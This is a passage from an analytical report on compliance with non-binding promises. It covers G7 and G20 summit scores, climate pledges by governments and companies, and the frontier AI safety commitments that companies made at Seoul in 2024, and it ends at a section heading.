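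The table does this for the latest final report on each forum: *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) and *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025). It counts each member's score on each commitment once.

| | G7, Kananaskis 2025 | G20, Rio 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | +0.61 | +0.40 |
| Converted to a percentage | 80% | 70% |
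| Full compliance (+1) | 66% | 50% |
| Partial compliance or work in progress (0) | 28% | 41% |
| Failure (−1) | 6% | 9% |

Rapson and Kirton report in *AI for Global Governance* that members have fully met 62 percent of G7 commitments and 54 percent of G20 commitments. These figures cover only commitments selected for scoring. For forecasting whether a government will do what it promised, they are better starting points than the published averages of 78 percent for the G7 and 71 percent for the G20.

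### Changes over time and between members

The G7's average compliance with its summit promises rose from 65 percent for 1975 to 1989 to 75 percent for 1996 to 2006, and to between 90 and 96 percent for the four summits from 2021 to 2024. It then fell to 80 percent for the 2025 Kananaskis summit. The long rise is hard to interpret because different researchers assessed different periods. Kokotsis's figure of 72 percent for 1988 to 1995, for example, covers only the United States and Canada.

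The promises changed too. In March 2026, John Kirton, who directs the G20 Research Group, classified commitments by whether members promised to do more than before. He found that 93 percent of the 15 commitments at the first summit in 1975 met that test, against 51 percent of the 128 made in 1996 and 60 percent of the 20 scored from 2025. He asks whether compliance rose because ambition fell. Three summits are too few to answer that, but leaders now publish many more promises that commit them to nothing new.

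The European Union, Canada and Britain usually score highest among members. The United States scored 27 percent on the Rio commitments, the lowest of any G20 member. It scored −1 on eight of the 13, including those on health systems, biodiversity and fiscal policy. Joe Biden was president when the United States made those promises in November 2024, and Donald Trump took office two months later. The United States scored 73 percent on the Kananaskis commitments, which Trump's own government had agreed to. The comparison is rough because the two sets of promises were different, but the most likely explanation is the change of government, as nobody could hold the new administration to its predecessor's promises.

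The Kananaskis results also show how wording affects scores. Every member scored +1 on a promise to "continue to work with" developing countries on quality infrastructure. The lowest score, −0.38, went to a promise to develop a roadmap, including minimum market criteria, for trading critical minerals, the metals used in electronics and batteries. No member scored +1 on it. Nearly any infrastructure project satisfies the first promise, but members can keep the second only by producing a specific document.

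### What the AI scores cover

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, December 2025) reported that members' compliance with G7 commitments on AI averaged 92 percent, well above the average for all subjects. Kirton concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise on AI at summits.

The 92 percent is the average score of four of the 57 commitments that G7 leaders made on AI between 2018 and 2024. A 2018 promise on retraining workers scored 75 percent, and a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" scored 100 percent. A 2021 promise to "aim to rally all partners" around a shared approach to AI scored 94 percent, and a 2023 commitment scored 100 percent. Two more commitments, from Kananaskis, scored 88 percent each, and including them brings the average to 91 percent. One was to keep investing in programmes that help small companies adopt AI, including with access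 to compute, and the other was to use AI in energy systems.

None of these commitments required a government to restrict frontier AI or test it for dangers, so the scores are very weak evidence of whether governments would keep a promise to do so. They mostly show that G7 governments support AI and spend money on it. The average is also lower in a larger sample. *G7 France*, a 2026 summit publication, gives an average of 74 percent for 22 commitments on digital subjects, AI and quantum technology, slightly below the G7's overall average.

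The G20 provides even less evidence on AI promises. The G20 Research Group counted five AI commitments among the 174 made in Rio, but none of the 13 commitments it scored for compliance was about AI. The closest to AI, on making digital platforms more transparent, scored 79 percent.

### What goes with higher compliance

Rapson and Kirton built statistical models from 5,994 member scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20, covering summits up to 2021. They report each effect as a percentage change. These must be changes in the odds, because the effect for G7 commitments that mention democracy or human rights is +105 percent, and doubling a probability of 62 percent would give more than 100 percent. The last column below applies each effect to a G20 promise with the average 54 percent chance of full compliance.

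| Feature of a G20 commitment | Change in odds | Implied chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers met after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| The member hosted the summit | +46% | 63% |
| More binding language | +37% | 62% |
| A multi-year timeframe | −37% | 43% |
| A stated date | −40% | 41% |
| A stated sum of money | −55% | 35% |

*Ministerial meetings* have the best evidence behind them. For the G7, a meeting before the summit raises the odds of compliance by 30 percent, which would take the average promise's chance of compliance from 62 to 68 percent. Kokotsis found in the 1990s that strong G7 ministerial bodies went with higher compliance, and Kirton later found the same for finance ministers and development promises. Meetings could help by giving officials a deadline and a reason to exchange information. But governments call ministers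 together on subjects they already care about, so the meeting may be a sign of commitment more than a cause of it.

Promises in more binding language had higher compliance in most comparisons, but outside the large G20 model the gaps are small or the samples tiny. *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton, Warren and Rapson, 2021) reports average compliance of 75 percent for strongly worded G7 climate promises and 72 percent for weakly worded ones. For the G20 the gap was ten points, but it is based on only seven strong promises and 14 weak ones, and the paper's summary reports the opposite result.

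The evidence is mixed on whether promises with *a stated date* have higher compliance. Studies of 30 to 42 G7 commitments on health, finance and development found higher compliance when there was a timetable, particularly a deadline within one year. In the much larger G20 sample, promises with dates did worse. How soon the deadline falls probably explains part of the difference, since G20 climate promises due within six months also did well. Promises with dates or sums of money are also easier to fail, because scorers have something definite to check.

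The number of promises a summit makes does not reliably predict compliance. Kirton and colleagues found that compliance with climate promises was higher when G7 summits made more of them and when G20 summits made fewer.

The effect of subject matter is just as inconsistent. Promises about international cooperation were among the most likely to be kept at the G7 and the least likely at the G20. The G7 kept its trade promises better than those on any other subject in von Furstenberg and Daniels's study, but trade was one of its worst subjects in the later data. Digital promises were kept better than average at both forums, by a much wider margin at the G7.

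Together, these features and economic conditions explained only 7.3 percent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8.3 percent for the G20. Rapson and Kirton accept that much of the rest may be due to unknown factors or chance. Each promise produces one score per member, so the thousands of scores come from only several hundred commitments, and the evidence on wording is weaker than it appears.

They nevertheless report that a machine-learning model correctly predicted compliance 88 percent of the time for the G7 and 86 percent for the G20, on scores kept out of its training. Always guessing full compliance would have been right about 62 and 54 percent of the time, and their simpler model reached 67 percent. They don't explain how they chose which scores to keep out. If they chose individual members' scores at random, the model could have learned how a promise turned out from Germany's and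 Japan's scores before predicting Canada's, so the high figures may overstate its accuracy. Predicting the results of a later summit would be a fairer test, and their published forecasts for the G20's 2023 summit in New Delhi make one possible.

### What a high score can hide

Governments can earn credit for actions that achieve little. The manual ranks a minister or official publicly repeating the promise as the weakest compliant action, followed by assigning someone to work on it and attending a meeting. Analysts weigh these together with spending and legislation, so a speech alone rarely earns +1. But a vague promise to "support" or "promote" something is easy to meet, and a large government does many things in a year that could count. When analysts find too many supporting actions to list, they may stop at about eight, once those are enough for full compliance.

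A member can also be scored as compliant without doing anything new. The manual requires "new or altered effort" and generally excludes actions taken before the summit, but a member that had already met a commitment in full gets +1 as long as it doesn't backtrack. For example, if the G7 promises to ratify a treaty, members that ratified it years ago comply automatically. A government that fulfils a commitment by chance may get credit too.

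Scorers have a lot of discretion. One passage of the manual bases each member's fair share of a joint funding promise on the size of its economy, while another describes that method as deceptive and treats government revenue as the better measure. In 2007, the United States had 45.6 percent of the G8 countries' combined economy but 26.2 percent of their combined government revenue. Its share of a $20 billion promise would be $9.1 billion by the first method and $5.2 billion by the second, so a $6 billion contribution would fall a third short of the first figure but exceed the second.

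The analysts work from public documents and news reports, and they give a score of −1 if a thorough search finds no evidence. This penalises secretive governments and favours those that issue many press releases. It could explain part of the high scores of Canada, Britain and the EU, and perhaps part of the advantage that hosts have. The researchers reply that missing information makes scores too low, and they invite governments and readers to send corrections. This is a fair answer to the charge that scores are inflated, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing countries.

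Easy promises are a more serious problem. Leaders choose what to put in the communiqué, and the researchers then choose which of those commitments to assess, partly by whether members can make progress on them within a year. According to the manual, leaders would hardly spend so much time negotiating promises they did not intend to keep. That is probably true, but it is also the selection effect that Downs and colleagues warned about.

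Kirton adjusts compliance scores for ambition. At the interim stage, the 12 Kananaskis commitments he classed as ambitious averaged 78 percent. He halved the scores of the eight unambitious ones, to an average of 35 percent, and combined the two groups for an adjusted total of 61 percent. The manual then presents the 35 percent as a finding and describes members' much higher compliance with ambitious promises as a paradox. But the halving produced most of that gap. Without it, the unambitious commitments averaged about 70 percent, which leaves a difference of eight points between groups of 12 and eight commitments.

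His measure also depends on the verb in each promise. It counts "promote" as ambitious but not "develop a roadmap", so it rates the promise to promote quantum investment, which every member fully met, as more ambitious than the minerals roadmap, which none fully met. The verb can't show how deep a promise is in Downs and colleagues' sense.

The scores also do not estimate what countries would have done without the summit. The researchers acknowledge that countries often make the same promise in other forums or in national speeches, and that only detailed tracing of decisions could show that the summit caused the action. They also defend non-compliance in some cases, since conditions may change so much that keeping a promise would be unwise, and they point out that summits can establish principles that no score captures. These are good reasons to treat the dataset as a record of compliance,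 as the researchers mostly do, and not as a measure of how effective summits are.

### When non-binding promises ask for more

Summit scores cover only non-binding promises, so they can't show what difference legal force makes. Two collections of case studies from around 2000 examined both binding and non-binding norms to find out.

Victor, Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff edited *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), a collection of 14 case studies in eight areas, including European air pollution, the North Sea and Baltic, whaling and trade in hazardous chemicals. They found that compliance with binding treaties was often high because governments agreed only to what they knew they could deliver. Governments could make more ambitious promises in non-binding instruments, because they worried less about being caught in breach and willing governments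 could go ahead without the rest.

In Europe, a binding 1988 protocol required countries to hold emissions of nitrogen oxides, pollutants from engines and power stations, at their 1987 level. Twelve of them also signed a non-binding declaration to cut emissions by about 30 percent by 1998. Several missed that target, so the declaration looks worse than the protocol if judged only on compliance. But a country that cut emissions by 20 percent would have missed the voluntary target while doing far more than the treaty required. The declaration also let each country choose any year from 1980 to 1986 as its baseline, which made the target easier for countries whose emissions had already fallen.

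In 1987, ministers from the North Sea states declared that they would roughly halve the nutrients flowing into vulnerable waters by 1995. Most states met this target for phosphorus, which comes largely from detergents and sewage, but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. The declaration was ambitious partly because environment ministers wrote it outside the slower treaty commissions, but it gave them no control over agriculture.

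*Commitment and Compliance* (2000), edited by the legal scholar Dinah Shelton, covers a wider range of subjects: the environment, trade and finance, human rights and arms control. It finds that states sometimes comply with non-binding norms, but that such norms rarely stand alone. They usually prepare the way for a treaty or fill in the details of one, and states comply more readily when an institution follows up. It is therefore difficult to attribute compliance to the norms themselves.

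One case is the United Nations General Assembly's call to end large-scale driftnet fishing on the high seas by the end of 1992. The resolution was not binding, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the main fleets, largely stopped. The United States had threatened trade sanctions against countries that continued, so the case is closer to Japan's promises on steel and chips than to a purely voluntary commitment. Campaigns against money laundering relied on public criticism instead. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, issued non-binding recommendations, and its members then reviewed one another's laws and published the results.

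The collection also covers promises by companies, including the Sullivan Principles. Drawn up in 1977 by the American minister Leon Sullivan, they asked American firms in apartheid South Africa to desegregate their workplaces and pay black and white workers equally. Outside assessors graded the signatories every year, and shareholders and city governments in the United States pressured companies with poor grades. Many firms earned good grades, but in 1987 Sullivan concluded that the principles had failed to end apartheid and called on the companies to leave South Africa.

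## Voluntary climate pledges by governments and companies

Researchers score G7 and G20 climate promises by judging what each government did. Other climate pledges state a quantity and a deadline, so outsiders can check them against the tonnes emitted or the dollars paid. The most useful precedents are four pledges by groups of governments, two of which have passed their original deadlines.

| Pledge | What governments promised | Baseline | Deadline | Latest result |
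|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen targets (2009–10) | Each country chose its own emissions target | 1990, 2005 or another year, or a forecast | 2020 | Of 34 countries, 15 met their targets, 12 missed, and 7 met them partly by shifting emissions abroad |
| Climate finance (2009) | Rich countries would mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones | None | 2020, then extended to 2025 | About $83 billion in 2020, $115.9 billion in 2022, $136.7 billion in 2024 |
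| Global Methane Pledge (2021) | A collective cut of 30 percent | 2020 | 2030 | Emissions rose 3.5 percent by 2023 |
| Paris Agreement targets (from 2015) | Each country chooses a target and sets a new one every five years | Chosen by each country | Mostly 2030, then 2035 | Seven G20 members likely to meet their 2030 targets, nine off track or uncertain |

### The Copenhagen targets for 2020

Negotiators at the Copenhagen climate summit in December 2009 hoped for a binding treaty but settled for an accord with no emissions targets for 2020. The accord instead encouraged countries to submit their own targets by 31 January 2010, as *Regaining momentum for international climate policy beyond Copenhagen* describes. The industrialised countries' pledges added up to a cut of 11 to 19 percent below 1990 levels. Those of emerging and developing economies added up to a cut of roughly 5 to 16 percent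 below "business as usual", a forecast of emissions without new policies. A country that writes its own forecast can make its target easier to meet by predicting fast growth. A year later in Cancún, governments formally took note of the developed countries' targets, according to the World Resources Institute's *Reflections on the Cancun Agreements* (2010). This made the targets part of the UN process but set no penalty for missing them.

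*Revisiting Copenhagen climate mitigation targets* (Eskander and colleagues, 2024) tracked carbon dioxide emissions in 34 mostly rich countries. Fifteen met their targets and 12 missed them. The other seven met their targets domestically but increased emissions elsewhere through the goods they imported, an effect known as carbon leakage. Counting only domestic emissions, which is how countries normally report them, 22 of the 34 countries (65 percent) complied. If those seven are counted as failures, the share falls to 44 percent.

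Both percentages count the European Union's members separately, although the EU had made a joint pledge to cut emissions 20 percent below 1990 levels. *Most countries are struggling to meet climate pledges from 2009* (2024), a summary from University College London, lists 34 countries, 27 of which belonged to the EU in 2010. Counting the EU once leaves eight pledges. The EU had cut its emissions by about a quarter by 2019, so it met its target before the pandemic. Croatia and the United States also met their targets, while Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland did not. By this count, three of the eight pledges were met.

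The choice of baseline made Europe's targets much easier to meet. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania met theirs largely because they had started with outdated, inefficient industry and later moved away from it. The Indian think tank CEEW calculates that the former communist economies cut emissions by 39 percent, but that their emissions had already fallen 38 percent between 1990 and 1997, when their economies shrank. A pledge made in 2010 against a 1990 baseline could therefore count emissions cuts from a recession that had ended more than a decade earlier. The 2008 financial crisis also helped. The European Commission acknowledged in 2010 that the crisis had "a major impact on the assumptions" behind the 20 percent target.

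The American result owes even more to circumstances. The United States pledged to cut emissions to about 17 percent below 2005 levels and expected Congress to pass a climate law to achieve this, but Congress never did. By 2019 emissions were about 13 percent below 2005 levels, in large part because cheap shale gas had displaced coal in power stations. State renewable energy rules and federal subsidies also contributed. The pandemic then cut emissions by about another tenth in a single year, which took the country past its target. Without the pandemic, the United States would probably have missed it.

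In general, countries that met their targets had moved to cleaner energy, especially away from coal, and used energy more efficiently. Many of those that missed had also become more efficient, but growth in income and population outpaced the gains. Whether a country met its target can also depend on which version of its pledge is used. Japan missed its original pledge of a 25 percent cut below 1990 levels but met the far weaker one that replaced it in 2013, after the Fukushima accident had shut its nuclear reactors.

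### A hundred billion dollars, on several counts

At Copenhagen, rich countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official tally, put the 2020 total at about $83 billion. The pledge had no baseline, but the OECD counted roughly $52 billion for 2013, the first year in its series. From that starting point, rich countries had delivered about 65 percent of the increase needed to reach the target by 2020. That is far better than China's record under Phase One or the EU's on buying American energy.

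Rich countries' climate finance first passed $100 billion in 2022, two years late, when it reached $115.9 billion. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. Governments had by then extended the goal to 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) reports that data for 2025 will be available in 2027 "at the earliest", about 18 years after the promise.

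The word "mobilise" made the target easier to reach, because it allows rich countries to count private investment that their public money attracted. Of the 2024 total, $101.6 billion was public money, down 2.6 percent from 2023, and $30.5 billion was private, up 33 percent. Most of the public money was lent, and the OECD's total counts loans at their full value, so $10 million lent counts as much as $10 million given. Whether rich countries have kept their promise, and in which year, depends on the counting rules.

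| What counts | First year at or above $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Everything in the OECD's total | 2022 ($115.9 billion) |
| Public money only | 2023 (about $104 billion) |
| Public money, with loans at half their face value | Not by 2024 (about $68 billion) |

The last row is an illustration based on the assumptions that two-thirds of the public money was loans and that a typical loan was worth half as much to the recipient as a grant. A lower assumed value for loans would give a smaller total.

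Each side has a reasonable argument. The OECD says its accounting follows the reporting rules agreed by the parties to the Paris Agreement, and the Copenhagen text did allow for private money, so the official total is a fair measure of compliance. But the total does not show how effective the money is. *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, from Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt, asks how much of it reaches the countries that need it most. Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, 7 percent of the total and less than in 2022.

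The effect of the pledge depends on how much of this money rich countries would have spent anyway as ordinary aid. The Copenhagen accord called for "new and additional" funding, but governments never agreed what it should be additional to. A donor can relabel an existing water project as climate adaptation and raise its total without spending more. Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026) notes that aid budgets have also shrunk sharply since 2024, and says that rich countries only "technically" exceeded the goal. The reported total more than doubled in 11 years, and some of the increase was real, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for how much.

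The missed deadline frustrated developing countries and made finance a source of tension at every annual climate conference. Governments have since adopted a larger goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with rich countries leading the effort to raise it. A narrower promise from 2021, to double adaptation finance between 2019 and 2025, was $5.8 billion short in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Meeting it would have required a 17 percent rise in 2025, when donors were cutting aid.

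### Methane

The Global Methane Pledge, launched in 2021, is a promise to cut human-caused emissions of methane, a short-lived but powerful greenhouse gas, to 30 percent below 2020 levels by 2030. By mid-2026, 159 national governments and the European Commission had joined, according to the NewClimate Institute's *Global Methane Pledge* (2026), but China had not. The target is collective and no signatory has its own share, so no single government can be shown to have broken the promise.

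Climate Action Tracker, a research group that monitors governments' climate policies, finds in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that methane emissions rose 3.5 percent between 2020 and 2023. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025) estimates emissions of about 352 million tonnes in 2020 and projects 369 million in 2030 under current laws, a rise of 5 percent. A 30 percent cut from the 2020 level would bring emissions down to about 246 million tonnes.

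The current projection of methane emissions in 2030 is 14 million tonnes lower than the one made in 2021, before the pledge. Meeting the target would have required a reduction of 137 million tonnes from the older projection, about ten times as much. It is also unclear how much of the improvement the pledge caused. IIASA's *Policy action key to unlocking cost-effective methane reductions* (2025), from the institute whose researchers did the modelling, attributes it to new waste rules in Europe and North America and slower growth in some gas markets. Some governments might have adopted the waste rules without the pledge, and the slower gas growth has more to do with the market than with policy.

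Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline* reports a larger improvement, from a projected rise of 13 percent to 5 percent. The 14 million tonnes account for only about four of those eight percentage points. The rest is probably an accounting change due to revised estimates of past emissions.

If governments fully carried out their announced plans, emissions would fall by 8 to 10 percent, at best about a third of the promised 30 percent. NewClimate Institute cites a study finding that using existing technology as fully as possible could achieve the whole 30 percent. The expected failure is therefore mostly because governments promised more together than they planned separately.

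### National targets under the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each country to submit a climate target every five years but lets the country decide what the target is. Governments were slow to meet even the binding requirement to submit. The third round was due in 2025, and by September only 60 countries had submitted or announced a target for 2035, the Mail & Guardian reported. *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott et al., 2026) puts the number at more than 137 by the end of the year.

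The 2030 targets are the first real test. The United Nations Environment Programme compares pledges with expected emissions every year. In 2025 it judged seven G20 members likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets and nine off track or uncertain, according to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. Carbon Pulse's *G20 emissions progress paints "sobering picture" for 2030 targets* (June 2026) reported on a study that found most of the G20 members it covered needed to cut emissions faster, and several needed to more than double their recent pace.

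UNEP's figures also show how easy some of the targets were. Under current policies, the G20 will emit about 2 billion tonnes more in 2030 than its targets allow. That total includes members heading for emissions well below their targets, which offset the excess of other members. Without that offset, the excess is up to 4 billion tonnes. Some governments therefore set targets that together allow up to 2 billion tonnes more than they are on course to emit. None of these cases provides a more direct measurement of the selection effect.

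Global emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, by 0.8 percent a year since 2016 compared with 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015. UNEP's 2026 summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), cites evidence that climate policies have had real effects and notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Emissions in 2025 were about level with 2024, at 58.4 billion tonnes, but only because a fall in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset a rise in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

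Changes in method and data also affect warming forecasts. UNEP lowered its projection of warming under current policies from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) attributes part of the drop to changes in method. Climate Action Tracker's projection rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in 2026, mostly because of updated data rather than new government action.

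The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026. Policy rollbacks had already added about 1 billion tonnes to the country's projected emissions, and UNEP expected the withdrawal to add about 0.1°C to the warming implied by countries' targets.

### Whose pledges the experts believed

In *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed more than 800 diplomats and scientists with experience of climate negotiations. They asked these experts how ambitious and credible national pledges were, and why countries made and honoured them. They then tested which national characteristics were associated with high credibility ratings.

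The experts rated the boldest pledges the most credible. This contradicts the expectation, which Downs and colleagues would share, that deeper promises are harder to believe. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor, and the EU scored exceptionally high. The costs and benefits of cutting emissions made no statistically significant difference. According to APSIA's *Stories from Our Community*, experts from rich countries mostly named climate change as their own country's motive, while those from most other countries stressed air pollution and economic growth.

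These ratings are opinions about the future, and the experts may have based them on a country's general reputation. That alone could produce a link between good institutions and credible pledges. A reputation for seriousness may also lead experts to see a pledge as ambitious. The selection effect offers a simple explanation for the finding on ambition, because countries whose voters and officials want to cut emissions promise more and are also more likely to deliver.

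Later events support the experts' poor rating of the United States in 2020. Lumkowsky told Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* that the ratings might be higher under President Biden, but Dannenberg thought the country still had a credibility problem even after Congress passed a large climate law in 2022. The rollbacks since 2025 have justified Dannenberg's caution. Europe's high rating also looks reasonable because the EU kept its joint promise for 2020, although the baseline was generous and the EU was late with its 2035 target.

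The emphasis on institutions has held up less well. Canada and New Zealand both have strong courts and competent civil services, but Climate Action Tracker names them alongside the United States as countries rolling back climate policy "at a staggering level". Canada also missed its Copenhagen target. Institutions that can deliver a policy reliably can also carry out a new government's decision to abandon it. An earlier framework from the LSE, applied to the G20 countries, may be more useful to forecasters because it lists a record of delivering on past climate commitments and the absence of policy reversals as separate signs of credibility. For example, the United States had already left the Paris Agreement once when it promised to cut emissions by half.

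### What became of 1,041 corporate targets

Companies also make voluntary climate pledges, but face less scrutiny than governments. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. These firms directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases that year, about 5 percent of the world total. The study used data from CDP, which collects companies' environmental disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's emissions from its own operations or its purchased energy. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

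By the companies' own reports, 633 met their targets (61 percent) and 88 missed them (9 percent). The other 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on their targets before the outcomes were due. For example, when 2020 came, the financial statements of Finland's national airline did not mention its goal for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new goals for 2025 and 2045.

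The share of companies that met their targets depends on how one counts the 320 that dropped theirs without reporting an outcome. Among firms that reported an outcome, 88 percent succeeded. If all 320 count as failures, the share falls to 61 percent. Some of the 320 had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones, and the group as a whole cut emissions about as much as the firms that succeeded. But 63 percent of the dropped targets that the researchers could check against disclosed emissions would have been missed. If that rate holds for all 320, about 72 percent of companies met their targets. This is probably still too high, because the sample leaves out companies that stopped reporting to CDP and nobody outside the firms checked the results.

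Firms faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms that failed, and 26 of those firms acknowledged the miss. Newspapers covered only three failures, all at firms that had admitted them. All 12 firms that issued press releases about their outcomes had met their targets. The researchers found no significant reaction to failure in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, except that one rating agency marked down firms that had missed unambitious targets. They call this a potential "free lunch", because announcing a target had improved both media sentiment and environmental ratings.

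Two of the three firms whose failures reached the press, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, underperformed on the stock market by 4 to 6 percent around the time of the coverage and faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. With only two cases, this could easily be chance. If the pattern is real, investors penalize companies that admit failure, which gives companies a reason to stay quiet about it.

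Firms that attracted more press coverage met their targets more often and dropped them less often. About 71 percent of American firms met their targets, against 59 percent of EU firms, although experts rated the EU government higher than the American one. The gap arose mostly because EU firms dropped more targets. Dropped targets were also more common in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure and carbon pricing. The researchers suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, or that firms elsewhere may report success more loosely.

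The study compares firms that had targets with one another, so it cannot show whether a target made a company cut emissions more than it otherwise would have. The pandemic also lowered many firms' emissions in the deadline year. Targets have kept spreading. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of those targets are at risk.

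### Does pledge and review work?

Diplomats call the Paris system of self-chosen targets and public progress reports "pledge and review". Under the agreement, each new target should be more ambitious than the last, which supporters call the ratchet. According to Duck of Minerva's *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition*, Victor and the journalist Andrew Revkin defended voluntary pledges before Paris. Revkin argued that the pursuit of binding targets had probably delayed progress, and Victor argued that voluntary pledges let willing countries move faster than the rest. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility*, an essay about Victor's survey, describes how credible pledges could lead to more pledges. They could persuade investors to fund clean technology, which would then get cheaper and make it easier for other governments to make pledges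 of their own.

There is some evidence that the Paris Agreement has helped reduce projected warming. According to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, current policies implied warming of just under 4°C by the end of the century when governments adopted the agreement, and just under 3°C by 2025. If countries met their targets, warming would be 2.3 to 2.5°C, compared with 3 to 3.5°C under the first round of targets. UNEP gives the agreement a pivotal role in this improvement, which is large and covers actual policies as well as promises.

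The opposing view is that the selection effect and cheaper technology explain most of the improvement. Solar panels became cheap largely because of German subsidies and Chinese industrial policy, much of which predates the Paris Agreement. The unused room in some G20 targets also supports this view. Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"* notes that no G20 member strengthened its 2030 target in the latest round. New pledges would cut emissions by 5 to 8 percent between 2025 and 2030, while UNEP's current pathway for returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100 requires 18 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Climate Action Tracker finds that collective action has essentially stalled for five years.

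Long deadlines make this worse. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz, 2026) identifies time inconsistency as a central theme of research on long-term promises. Time inconsistency means that a policy that suits a government when it makes a promise may no longer suit it, or its successor, when the costs fall due. A leader can win praise for announcing a 2050 target but will not be in office when it has to be met.

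The transparency rules work better than the ratchet. Countries submit reports every two years, and outsiders can now say which G20 members are behind and by how much. Nobody could do this reliably for a third of the companies in the 2020 study. But there is little sign that this reporting has made lagging governments speed up. Countries that are behind on their 2030 targets have mostly responded by setting new ones for 2035.

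On balance, the data since 2021 support the sceptics, because promises have grown while policies have barely changed. The record from 2015 to 2021 is harder to judge, because the Paris Agreement coincided with a fall in the price of clean energy and each may have helped the other. Defenders can also fairly question whether binding targets would have worked better. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target.

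## What AI companies promised governments about safety

AI companies' safety promises get closer attention than the corporate climate targets that lapsed unreported, because only 26 firms have made the main promises and several watchdogs track them. But the promises are harder to judge, because most concern decisions that companies make in private.

Companies have made these promises in three rounds. They made eight commitments to the Biden White House from July 2023, agreed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments with the British and South Korean governments in May 2024, and signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. The 2024 round is the best test so far, because its deadline has passed and anyone can check whether the companies produced what they promised.

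### What the companies agreed at Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and G42 of Abu Dhabi. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Britain's prime minister said the commitments would ensure "transparency and accountability", according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but told Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that regulation would have to follow.

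The companies' main promise was to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework explains how a company will measure and limit severe risks from its models. Each framework had to set thresholds, the levels at which a risk would become intolerable, and describe what the company would do if a risk reached one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

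| Promise | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the French summit | Yes |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and explain them | Partly, since anyone can read a threshold but not always tell what would cross it |
| Explain how "if at all" outsiders help to assess risks | Yes, though "not at all" would be a sufficient answer |
| Announce changes of approach, with reasons | Yes, by comparing versions |
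| Assess risks before releasing a model | Only from what the company publishes |
| Protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft | Hardly |
| Hold back a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | No, unless the company says it has done so |

Under the last promise, the company chooses the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it and whether its safeguards are good enough. If a company releases every model it builds, outsiders cannot tell whether all of them were safe enough or the company ignored the promise. The companies agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not say who should be able to make that assessment.

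The companies also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they explained the changes publicly. A company can therefore weaken its framework, give its reasons and still comply with the Seoul text.

### Who published a framework

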